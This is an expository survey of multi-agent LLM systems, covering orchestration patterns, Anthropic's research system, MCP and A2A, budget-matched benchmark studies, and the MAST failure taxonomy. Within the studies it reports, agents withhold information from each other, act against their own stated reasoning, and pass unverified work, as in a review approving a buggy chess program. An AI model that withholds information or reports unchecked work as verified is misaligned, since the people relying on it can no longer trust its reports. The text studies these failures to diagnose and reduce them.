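With a shared blackboard, agents post findings or open questions to a common store instead of messaging each other directly, and any agent can read an entry and build on it. Processes in Linda, a programming model from 1985, already coordinated through a shared space without having to know one another's names. However, no agent has to respond to an entry, and several may respond to the same one. Blockchain News, summarising Anthropic's guide, describes agents that keep reacting to each other's updates without reaching a result.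 The remedy it reports is a firm stopping rule, such as a time budget or a test of whether the findings are still changing.

A message bus is similar, but the program delivers each new event to the agents that have subscribed to that type of event. Developers can add an agent without rewriting the others. However, failures can be harder to trace, because an investigator may have to follow a chain of events through the logs of several agents.

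Designs with central control dominated in 2025. Weber cites a collection of case studies from one framework platform, in which orchestrator-worker and router-worker were the most common patterns. This is limited evidence of overall use because companies choose which projects to publish. The finding is consistent with Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (January 2026), which recommends an orchestrator with subagents as a starting point and adds that teams often build several agents where one would perform better.

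### What messages leave out

Separate contexts are both the main benefit and the main difficulty of a multi-agent system. Each worker can fill its own context window with material on one part of the task, have its own instructions and tools, and run at the same time as the others. But the other agents have access only to what it puts into a message or a shared file. Kim and colleagues call the overhead of compressing shared knowledge into messages a "coordination tax". A single agent avoids this overhead because its whole history stays in one context until the window is full.

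Suppose three workers each read 100,000 tokens and write a report of 1,000 tokens. The orchestrator receives 3,000 tokens, or 1% of the material. A single agent with a window of 200,000 tokens could not have held all the documents at once. But each worker decides what to leave out before it knows what the others have found. The worker with the branch records might omit a three-week closure because the annual total looks normal, even though the closure would explain a puzzling result in the survey. An orchestrator's authority to overrule a worker is of little use if the report omits evidence of the worker's mistake.

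An orchestrator's instruction to a worker, like a summary, can leave out a restriction, such as the ban on changing the appendix of the library's report. The worker then has no way to know about the restriction.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov explain why messages between LLM agents are harder to manage than messages between conventional programs. An agent can respond differently to the same input. The messages are in ordinary language, so the recipient can't rely on a fixed format. Their meaning can also change gradually over several exchanges without an obvious error at any step. For example, one agent reports 47,400 visits, the orchestrator relays the figure as "visitors", and another agent treats it as a count of people. The developer can require fixed fields for a figure, its unit and its source, and the program can reject a message that lacks one, but it can't easily detect a field with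 the wrong content.

### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a commercial product that combines several of these patterns. The product answers research questions by searching the web and any other sources the user connects, such as Google Workspace.

1. A lead agent reads the question, plans the research and saves the plan to external memory. The program truncates the agent's context if it exceeds 200,000 tokens, and the saved copy ensures that the plan survives.
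2. The lead agent starts several subagents, typically three to five, which run in parallel. Each receives an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of its part.
3. Each subagent searches, evaluates the results, refines its next query and returns its findings.
4. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether they are sufficient. If not, it changes its strategy or starts more subagents.
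5. A citation agent compares the finished report with the source documents and identifies where the citations belong.

The citation step adds a short pipeline to the end of a planner-executor design. The lead agent decides what to investigate, which findings to use and when to stop. Anthropic describes the citation agent as attributing claims to sources and does not mention whether it can reject the report.

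In early versions of Anthropic's system, subagents divided work poorly when their assignments were too brief. Told only to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Some runs also started 50 subagents for a simple question. Anthropic then wrote more detailed assignments and explicit rules about effort. Under these rules, finding a simple fact takes one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison takes two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may take more than ten subagents.

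The lead agent in the 2025 system also waited for a group of subagents to finish and couldn't redirect them in the meantime. The subagents couldn't coordinate with each other, so one slow search could delay the entire run. Even so, Anthropic reports that parallel subagents and parallel tool calls reduced research time by up to 90% for complex questions.

When users complained that agents had missed obvious information, the developers could not tell whether the cause was a poor query, a poor source or a failed tool. They could diagnose such cases only after adding full tracing to the live system.

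According to Anthropic, its agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. A multi-agent run therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as a typical agent run. These figures describe general use, and people may give the larger system harder questions. *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers* (Coleman, 2026), an account of Anthropic's January guidance, reports that multi-agent systems use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks. The extra tokens go into repeating context for each agent, exchanging coordination messages and summarising results for hand-overs.

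Anthropic has since published designs that avoid the wait for the slowest subagent. Its *Async Multi-Agent Orchestration with Claude* provides code for two arrangements behind the multi-agent results Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.8. One is a team with a fixed number of agents. In the other, an agent starts subagents asynchronously and keeps working while they run. Every agent has an inbox for messages. The code demonstrates the mechanics without a real task, so it doesn't show when either arrangement helps.

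In November 2026, Anthropic reported a much larger example, in which a thousand agents with general tools and a shared database worked on Fermat's Last Theorem and managed to reproduce a formal proof of it. The agents ran on a early build of the model Claude Fable 5.2. Formal proofs suit a shared database unusually well because a program can check each step before other agents build on it, while no comparable test exists for a market report or a medical history.

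### Shared files and conflicting edits

A shared store can reduce how much information is lost in messages between agents. Anthropic recommends that subagents save code, reports and charts as files and send the lead agent only a reference. Another agent can then open the original instead of relying on successive paraphrases. This also saves tokens, since the lead agent doesn't have to read a long document into its context and write it out again.

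Agents that share files can overwrite each other's work. Suppose two agents open chapter 3 of the library's report at the same time. One corrects the number of visits and saves the chapter. The other, still working from the old text, improves the introduction and saves its version, which restores the wrong number. Both tools report success, so neither agent has any sign that the correction was lost.

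To prevent this, developers can give each agent different files, which works only if the task divides cleanly. They can also lock a file while one agent edits it, which makes the others wait, or give each agent a separate copy and merge the changes later, as human programmers do. Merging software detects two edits to the same line, but it may miss edits that conflict in meaning. If one agent renames a function while another adds a call to the old name in a different file, the changes merge without an error, but the program fails. Coding agents are known to be weak at this kind of coordination. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that they perform much worse when two share a task than when one does it alone.

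An entry in shared memory can influence every agent that reads it, even if the agent that wrote it had no authority to instruct the others. Recording each entry's author, date and source helps readers judge it. For important facts, the program can allow only one agent to write entries or require a person to approve them.

### What MCP and A2A standardise

Two open protocols make it easier to connect agents, but they leave most of these decisions to the developer. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects models to tools and data. Weber explains that it gives services a uniform format for describing their functions and how a model may call them. Without a common format, five applications that each use 20 services could need 100 connectors. With MCP, each application and each service implements the protocol once, for a total of 25 implementations.

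MCP doesn't guarantee that a tool's description is accurate or clear. Anthropic found that the unfamiliar tools agents encountered had descriptions that varied widely in quality, and that a bad description could lead an agent to take the wrong approach. The application's developer has to decide which agents receive which tools and which calls need a person's approval.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, connects agents, including those built by different developers. An agent publishes a machine-readable "agent card" that lists its skills, address and login requirements. Another agent can use the card to send it a task, exchange messages about the task, check whether the task needs more input or has reached another status, and receive the results. The agents don't have to reveal their prompts, memory or tools to each other, which protects trade secrets but also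 limits what an overseer on either side can inspect.

A2A doesn't specify how to split a task, verify that an agent has the skills listed on its card, or decide whose answer prevails in a disagreement. It also doesn't ensure that agents use words to mean the same thing. If the library's agent asks another library's agent for the number of loans, the protocol can deliver the request and the answer, but the two agents may differ on whether a renewal counts as a loan.

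*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) argues more broadly that fixed communication protocols are too rigid for the variety of situations in which independently built agents will meet. This objection is stronger against fixed conversation scripts than against A2A, which standardises how messages travel but leaves their content open. Agents using A2A still have to notice when they mean different things by a term such as "loans" and ask each other for clarification.

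## When several agents do better than one

A team of agents makes more model calls than a single agent, and each message between agents omits some information. But a team can search several sources at once, compare separate attempts and use more than one context window. Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with the independent, centralised, decentralised and mixed topologies, and found that whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks depends heavily on the task.

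### Six interactive tasks

Much of the earlier evidence for teams of agents came from tasks that a model can complete without looking anything up or trying anything out. Kim and colleagues cite 89% accuracy with five agents on HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes short functions from complete specifications. Voting works well there because one agent's mistake doesn't change the task for the others. In longer tasks, a wrong action can spoil every later step. Kim and colleagues therefore chose six benchmarks in which an agent has to act, read the result and adapt.

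Kim and colleagues tested nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The most capable were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testing each model in five arrangements gave 45 configurations per benchmark, except on two benchmarks that had 40 because Anthropic had retired one of the models, for a total of 260. All configurations had the same tools and task prompts. The researchers also intended to match the total number of iterations, but the teams probably had larger budgets, as the previous section explained.

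| Benchmark | Task | Single agent's success | Best reported change with a team | Worst reported change with a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | finding information across web pages | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| WorkBench | office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
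| Terminal-Bench | command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing reported software faults | 52.2% | −2.1% (mixed) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (mixed) | −70.0% (independent) |

Centralised teams raised the success rate on the finance tasks from 34.9% to 63.1%, while independent teams lowered it on PlanCraft from 56.8% to 17.0%. The average relative change across all benchmarks and team topologies was −0.3%, which is of little use to a developer with a particular task in mind.

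Kim and colleagues used execution traces to explain the contrast between finance and planning. In one PlanCraft task, the agents had to craft a diorite wall, a type of stone block. A single agent took three turns to look up the recipe (six pieces of diorite in a two-by-three grid), move the diorite into the grid and craft the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. But the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the crafting agent did any necessary work. The team used much of its budget on messages about a task too small to divide.

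In a finance task, a single agent searched the web for merger news and got superficial results. It then looked briefly at company filings and spent turns three to seven moving between sources without covering enough of them. In a centralised team, one agent covered news and regulation, another covered filings and a third covered the effects on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. None of the three had to wait for another's result before starting.

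The finance tasks score 0.41 and PlanCraft 0.42 on Kim and colleagues' complexity scale, which runs from 0 to 1, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the difference. But each crafting step in PlanCraft depends on the previous one, whereas an agent working on the finance tasks can read news and filings in any order.

The traces explain only part of the finance result, however. Independent teams, whose agents all received the whole question and exchanged nothing, still improved by 57%, about 70% of the centralised teams' gain. Much of the benefit may have come from making several attempts rather than dividing up the sources.

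### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also looked for a rule that would predict when a team helps. They fitted a regression, a formula that estimates a configuration's success rate from properties such as the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents. In this formula, the effect of adding agents depends on P, the success rate of a single agent:

effect of agents = (0.040 − 0.236P) × log(1 + n)

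Here n is the number of agents, and the regression measures both P and the logarithm in standard deviations from their averages. The effect falls to zero when P is 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17 standard deviations above average, which corresponds to a success rate of roughly 45%. Above that rate, the formula predicts that adding agents will make the result worse. Kim and colleagues explain that a strong single agent leaves little room for improvement, while the coordination overhead stays the same. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the threshold matched the results for 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

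The exact figure of 45% deserves little weight. The 95% confidence interval for the coefficient 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and that uncertainty alone would put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The coefficient 0.236 is more secure, but after correcting for testing many terms at once, Kim and colleagues call it only "suggestive". They still describe the threshold as their most robust finding, because the single-agent success rate itself remains significant under both of their stricter tests. However, that term shows only that tasks which suit a single agent also tend to suit a team, not when a team does worse.

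The benchmark results loosely fit the rule. A single agent succeeds on 62.9% of WorkBench tasks, yet decentralised teams did slightly better. On Terminal-Bench, a single agent succeeds on only 34.4% of tasks, but the best reported gain from using a team was negligible. A team has room to improve on a low single-agent score, but the task must also divide well among agents.

The regression explains about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations that Kim and colleagues held out of the fitting (cross-validated R² of 0.373). A much simpler version, with only the model's capability and the numbers of tools and agents, reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little. The full formula is better at ranking arrangements, and it picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for a formula based on capability alone. Those configurations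 came from the same six benchmarks, though, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that success rates on an unfamiliar benchmark are much harder to predict. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench also contributed only 20 tasks per configuration, so each of their results has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

Kim and colleagues also conclude from the regression that coordination hurts team performance more when a task involves many tools. The coefficient they rely on doesn't support this well. It is negative for the product of efficiency and tool count, and a single agent has the highest efficiency, so taken by itself the term counts against the single agent as the number of tools grows. The raw results don't fit the rule either. Decentralised teams gained slightly on WorkBench, which has 16 tools, while centralised teams lost 19.2% on Terminal-Bench, which has two.

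Kim and colleagues conclude in the title of the journal version (*Nature Machine Intelligence*) that capable models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration. This would follow if the threshold is real, since better models will pass it on more tasks. But newer models have overtaken all nine used for the main results, and the relationship may have changed. A check on other models covered only BrowseComp-Plus, where the formula's predictions for teams were wrong by about six percentage points on average.

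### What "error amplification" measures

Kim and colleagues report an error amplification of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. They estimated these figures from the tokens in execution traces to show how much extra work coordination failures cause. The figures don't compare numbers of wrong answers. A single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks overall, so an independent team couldn't give 17 times as many wrong answers.

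At the task level, a team's failure rate is only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's. The overall averages give similar or lower ratios. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks, 1.18 times the single agent's rate, and centralised teams failed on 53.7%, about the same as the single agent.

The trace-level measure also did little to explain success. Its regression coefficient was 0.014, which was far from statistically significant (p = 0.658). One reason may be that Kim and colleagues used a single value per topology for every benchmark, so the measure can't reflect how errors spread in a particular kind of task. Decentralised teams had a higher trace-level amplification than centralised teams (7.8 compared with 4.4) but a slightly better average success rate. The figures therefore don't establish that an orchestrator prevents wrong answers, although the poor results of independent teams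 on four of the six benchmarks suggest that joining answers without checking them is a bad design.

### Several agents or several samples?

To tell whether several agents do better because they communicate or because they do more work, a researcher needs a baseline that uses extra computation without communication. The usual one is self-consistency, in which a model answers the same question several times and the program takes the most common answer. If each answer has a 70% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the majority of five answers is right about 84% of the time.

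A model's errors are usually correlated, which reduces this benefit. For the purpose of averaging out random errors, K answers with a correlation of ρ between each pair are worth

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five answers with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth only about 1.7. The same limit applies to a team whose members all run on the same model.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) applies this comparison to a study of debate by Choi, Zhu and Li (2025). Across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, average accuracy was 0.670 for a single run, 0.715 for a debate with five agents and two rounds, and 0.747 for a vote over five samples. Those samples were the answers the debaters wrote before reading one another's, so the debate took more computation than the vote, but its accuracy was about three percentage points lower.

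The vote also used far fewer tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the number of independent samples that would use as many tokens as a debate:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

K is the number of agents and T the number of rounds. A sample consists of a prompt and an answer, and r is the answer's share of its tokens. In each round, every agent reads the prompt and writes an answer, which accounts for KT samples. From the second round on, each of the K agents also reads the previous answers of the K − 1 others, and each of these adds r of a sample. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the debate costs as much as

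5 × 2 + 1 × 5 × 4 × 0.5 = 20 samples.

A third round would raise this to the equivalent of 35 samples, or 52.5 if the agents reread the messages from all earlier rounds instead of only those from the last round.

Exact equality is hard to arrange, since two systems can match in tokens and still differ in price, waiting time or use of tools. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore requires only an inequality. A researcher who wants to credit a team with a gain must compare it with a baseline that used at least as much of the chosen resource. To rule out a gain, the researcher needs only a baseline that did as well with no more of that resource. By this test, the five-sample vote is enough to show that Choi and colleagues' debate gained nothing from its discussion, even though the vote used far fewer resources.

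*PACE* also applies the test to 516 multi-agent configurations from nine published studies. A baseline with no more resources matched or beat the team in 356 cases, the team beat a suitable baseline in 51, and the other 109 could not be decided. In 123 comparisons a team had beaten a single run, but 53 of those teams lost their lead against a baseline with repeated sampling. Only 15 of those 53 original leads were clearly larger than chance would explain. On average, teams were 4.2 percentage points less accurate than baselines with repeated sampling or a matched budget.

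This audit is not a fair sample of the literature. Six of its nine studies were designed to examine claims for multi-agent systems sceptically, and one study supplies 180 of the 516 configurations. The audit takes only 18 comparisons from Kim and colleagues, all on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, so it omits the finance tasks on which teams did best. Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's statistical model, a new study could also still find teams ahead. The audit does show convincingly that a team's win over a single run is poor evidence that communication between agents helped.

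### Equal budgets for reasoning

Tran and Kiela (2026) tested the budget objection directly in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They gave a single agent and several kinds of team the same total limit on thinking tokens, the text a model uses for intermediate reasoning. The questions came from two datasets, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and answering them requires connecting several facts. They used four models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families.

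| Thinking-token limit | Single agent's average accuracy | Highest team average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% (debate) |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% (debate) |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% (debate) |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% (debate) |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% (debate) |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% (parallel roles) |

Teams had a higher average than the single agent only at 100 tokens, where Tran and Kiela say no system produced useful reasoning. From 500 tokens upwards the single agent had the highest average, but its lead never exceeded three points and had almost disappeared by 10,000 tokens. Debate still did better in some cases, such as with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue. So when token budgets are equal, teams lose their apparent advantage and the single agent does only slightly better on average.

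The thinking-token limit favored the teams in one respect, because it didn't count prompts, which a team has to repeat for each agent. It was also only an upper limit, and the single agent generally used less of it. However, Google's interface reports Gemini's thinking tokens only approximately, so the Gemini comparisons are less exact.

Tran and Kiela also compared which questions a single agent and a sequential pipeline answered correctly. In the pipeline, a planner splits the question into steps and successive workers solve them. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent alone was right on 124 MuSiQue questions and the pipeline alone on 72. Both were right on 265 and both wrong on 714. The pipeline considered about twice as many people, places and other entities. This sometimes led it to an answer that the single agent had missed, but more often it drifted away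 from the question. Choosing perfectly between the two systems for each question would have beaten using either alone, but nobody knows in advance which one will be right.

### Why discussion adds no information to shared evidence

Both papers use a result from information theory, the data processing inequality, to explain why a discussion can fail to help. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the agents have read, and M the messages they write after reading it. Then

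I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Messages that depend only on C can't reveal more about Y than C itself does. If five agents all have the library's annual report and nothing else, no discussion can tell them about a branch closure that the report omits.

The theorem applies to an ideal reader. A real model can overlook a fact on its first reading and notice it when another agent mentions it. Discussion can therefore improve an answer even when it adds no information, but so can a second attempt or a longer chain of reasoning. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi accordingly says that the theorem doesn't prove that voting beats debate when both use the same amount of compute, a question that only an experiment can settle.

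Tran and Kiela tested how much the ideal-reader assumption matters by corrupting the text, using one model, Qwen3, with a fixed budget. When they replaced 30% of the text's tokens with random ones, the single agent still beat the sequential pipeline. At 70% the pipeline was clearly better, perhaps because separate steps helped it filter out the noise. But when they only added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. A long or untidy document is therefore not enough reason to use several agents.

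Several agents can do better than one when they hold different evidence. Suppose a library wants to know whether an odd number of its three branches closed early, and each of three agents has the records of one branch. Two agents can only guess, even if they pool their records, but all three together can work out the answer. The agents must therefore communicate unless one of them can read all the records.

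In practice, agents that hold different information don't always share it. *PACE* tested five agents that had to choose among four candidates. All five saw four clues that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further clues that favoured the right one. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, chose correctly 92.5% of the time when a single call contained all the clues. When the clues were divided among agents that debated, the figure fell to 18.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The agents shared all their private clues in only 6% of cases. Debate still beat a vote among 30 agents that each saw only some of the clues and did not confer. The vote was right only 1% of the time because the shared clues pointed to the wrong candidate.

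A more capable model won't necessarily share more. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes a test of eight models that were told to maximise their group's revenue and faced no penalty for helping. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of models that weren't competent enough to cooperate, and small incentives for sharing helped models that could cooperate but didn't. A developer who divides evidence among agents should therefore specify what each one must report. If all the evidence fits in one context window, giving it all to one agent is usually safer.

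### When agreement does harm

A debate also changes agents' minds in both directions. *PACE* models this with two rates. In each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, the correction rate, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b, the corruption rate. If a fraction p of agents is right before the round, the fraction afterwards is

p′ = p + a(1 − p) − bp

The round helps only if the corrections, a(1 − p), outnumber the corruptions, bp. They balance when

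p* = a / (a + b)

With a correction rate of 0.2 and a corruption rate of 0.1, p* is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. Agents that start at 50% accuracy improve to 55% in one round, but those that start at 80% fall to 76% after one round and 73% after two. Accuracy falls from 80% because there are four times as many right answers to corrupt as wrong ones to correct, which outweighs corruption being half as likely as correction.

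The model keeps both rates the same however many of the other agents are right. In a real debate, a correct agent is probably more likely to give way when the other four agree on a wrong answer than when some of them agree with it. The value of 0.67 is therefore an illustration and has no direct connection with Kim and colleagues' 45%. But the model shows how discussion between good agents can lower their accuracy even when each agent is more likely to correct an error than to adopt one.

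Llama 3.1 8B showed signs of this on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of the model debate for three rounds, which took 19,571 tokens per question and reached 56.7% accuracy. A vote over 16 samples reached 58.1% with 13,982 tokens. The difference in accuracy is within the margin of error, but all five debaters agreed on a wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. Such agreement could easily mislead anyone who treats consensus as a sign of reliability.

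An external check can reduce the harm from bad revisions. If a test accepts every correction but lets through only one in ten changes from right to wrong, the corruption rate in the example falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and p* rises to about 0.95. This is a strong argument for giving agents a test suite or a calculator. But a fair comparison has to give the single agent the same check, because it can also use the check to reject bad revisions.

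### Where the case for a team is strongest

Most of the evidence for the budget objection comes from questions with short, fixed answers. Tran and Kiela used only text and no tools, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's main experiment used multiple choice. Kim and colleagues' interactive tasks are closer to what agents do in practice, but their budgets were less equal. None of these studies combines realistic tasks, strictly matched resources and a strong voting baseline.

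Voting is also unsuitable for much of the work people give to agents. Five research reports can each contain different correct findings, so a program can't simply pick the most common answer. For open-ended output, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing a team against a baseline that generates several independent drafts, then uses one more call to read them all and write the final version. This baseline is itself a minimal multi-agent design, so the practical choice may be between a simple team and an elaborate one.

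Anthropic's research system is the best-known commercial example of an apparent gain. In 2025, the company reported that a lead agent with subagents outperformed a single agent on its internal research evaluation. Outsiders can't repeat that test, and a multi-agent run uses nearly four times as many tokens as a typical agent run. Tran and Kiela point out that Anthropic itself attributes much of the advantage to the additional computation.

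That explanation weakens the claim that collaboration improves reasoning, but the practical benefit remains. A single agent can't always make good use of four times as many tokens, because its context window fills up. When each agent has its own window, a team can use the extra tokens to read sources that a single agent would have left unread. This helps most when the parts of the task are mostly independent, because each worker can then write a short report without losing important connections.

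Comparisons at equal token cost also leave out the time that parallel subagents save. Someone who needs to find the cause of a service outage may be willing to pay four times as much for an answer in a fraction of the time. But independent samples can run in parallel too, so saving time does not by itself justify having agents exchange messages.

Mixing different models in one team has had modest results so far, though it should help if the models make different mistakes. In a preliminary test on BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams with mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed decentralised teams gained two points, mostly because of their stronger members. In centralised teams, strong workers mattered more than a strong orchestrator, which suggests that a developer with a limited budget should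 save on the orchestrator first.

Larger teams don't reliably help either. Kim and colleagues varied the number of agents from one to nine for two Gemini models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. The more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from a centralised team of more than five, and its decentralised teams peaked at a smaller size than Flash's. They also conclude that with more than three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each agent too little room to reason. The result for Gemini 2.0 Flash shows that this limit isn't universal, so a developer has to test team size on the task and model in question.

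## How systems of several agents fail

A success rate shows that a team of agents did badly but not why. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked for the reasons by reading the traces of multi-agent runs, and sorted the failures into the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Many later studies apply its categories or compare their own with them.

### The MAST taxonomy

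The NeurIPS version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* bases its failure categories on 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. Expert annotators described the failures they saw, compared notes and grouped similar cases until further traces produced no new types. Three annotators then labelled the same traces separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

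Cemri and colleagues then had an LLM label more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, whose agents play roles in a software company. The shares in the table come mainly from the LLM's labels, which matched the experts' with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77.

| Group | Failure mode | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
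| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| | Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 0.9% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
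| | Acting against one's own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification (24%) | Ending too early | 6.2% |
| | No verification or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | 9.1% |

An earlier version of the paper gave the three groups 42%, 37% and 21%, and those figures still circulate.

In one system-design failure, a user asked ChatDev for a chess game that accepts moves in standard notation, such as "Qd4", but the agents built one that takes pairs of coordinates. This counts as disobeying the task specification because the user had stated the requirement at the start.

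In AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone apps, a supervisor agent asked a phone agent to log in to an account but gave it the wrong kind of username. The phone agent had information about the required format but didn't pass it on. The supervisor didn't ask about the format and gave up on the task after several failed attempts. In MAST, the phone agent's error is classified as withholding information and the supervisor's as failing to ask for clarification.

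ChatDev also showed incomplete verification when its review passed a chess program because the code compiled. The review never tested the program against the rules of chess, and the program had bugs that appeared only when it ran.

MAST's failure rates come from benchmark tasks in coding, mathematics and general assistance, but Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite MAST for the claim that multi-agent systems fail "in production" at rates between 41% and 87%. They also cite it for the claim that 79% of failures come from specification and coordination rather than from the limits of the model. The 79% is the sum of the first two groups of failures in the older version of MAST, and those labels describe what went wrong in a trace, not the cause. For example, an agent may repeat a step or act against its own reasoning because the underlying model is weak. Those two modes make up 29% of the failures,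 and both also occur in single agents.

Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two frameworks, including ChatDev, which originally solved 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%). It solved 11 (34.4%) after they rewrote the role descriptions so that only senior agents could end a discussion. It solved 13 (40.6%) when they let the work loop back until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that it satisfied every review, but this version still failed on 19. On HumanEval, where ChatDev already scored 89.6%, neither repair added more than two percentage points.

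The other framework, AG2, solved mathematics problems. A clearer prompt with a section on verification raised its accuracy by about five points with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Dividing the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier raised accuracy nearly as much with GPT-4o, but by less than one point with GPT-4. The benefit of changing the topology can therefore depend on the model.

### How later systems changed the picture

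The share of each failure mode in MAST depends on the frameworks and models of its time, such as GPT-4o. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied the taxonomy to over 1,600 failed runs of systems in which an agent can consult a stronger model. The dominant errors were incorrect verification and ignoring another agent's input. The latter had accounted for only 1.9% of the failures in MAST. Ignored advice was particularly common on the software tasks of SWE-bench when the agent didn't allocate its own consultations. It was much rarer on τ²-bench, which tests conversations with customers. Some failure modes can occur only when agents communicate, so a design that adds messages between agents can fail in more ways.

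A larger difference appears outside benchmark runs. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures that developers had reported on GitHub while building, connecting and maintaining agent systems, and sorted them into 65 types. Of these cases, 63% fell into types with no counterpart in MAST, though that figure depends on how one matches the two lists. When the researchers inspected 50 cases individually, they judged that MAST could not express 39 of them, compared with 33 when they matched by type. They also acknowledge that MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination.

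MAST also assumes that the agents belong to one system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that act for different people or organisations and keep their own private records. Three MAST modes (repeating steps, losing the conversation history and restarting the conversation) do not apply there because they presuppose a shared process. Other modes change meaning. Withholding information is a failure inside a team, but an agent negotiating a purchase for a company should withhold the highest price the company would pay from the seller's agent.

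Despite these limits, failure labels can guide repairs by showing developers which failures occurred, which a benchmark score alone does not show. In December 2025, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) worked with IBM Research to apply MAST for this purpose to agents that diagnose faults in IT systems.

### How one error spreads through a team

An unverified claim does more damage when other agents build on it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this spread in the way epidemiologists model an infection. They follow one false claim and define sᵢ(t) as the probability that agent i relies on it in round t. The transmission rate β is the probability that one agent's message leads a reader to adopt the claim. The correction rate δ is the probability that an agent which has adopted the claim drops it again. One round then gives

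sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

where j runs over the agents whose messages agent i reads. The first term covers agents that already relied on the claim and didn't correct it. The second covers agents that didn't rely on it and adopted it from at least one message.

While few agents rely on the claim, the equation is almost linear, and the claim spreads further if

βρ(A) > δ

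Here A is the table of who reads whom, and its spectral radius, ρ(A), is the factor by which the connections multiply an influence each round once the pattern of spread has settled. In a full mesh of five agents, each agent reads four others, so the radius is 4. In a two-way star, the orchestrator reaches four workers, but each worker reaches only the orchestrator. An influence that travels out and back is multiplied by 4 × 1 over two rounds, so the radius is √4 = 2.

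Suppose the transmission rate is 0.1 and the correction rate 0.3. In the star, βρ(A) is 0.2, which is less than 0.3, so the error dies out. If the orchestrator relies on it with a probability of 2% and each worker with 1%, the next round gives

orchestrator: 0.7 × 2% + 0.1 × 4 × 1% = 1.8%
each worker: 0.7 × 1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.9%

Every probability has fallen by a tenth. In the mesh, βρ(A) is 0.4 and the error grows. If each of the five agents starts at 1%, each reaches 0.7 × 1% + 0.1 × 4 × 1% = 1.1% in the next round.

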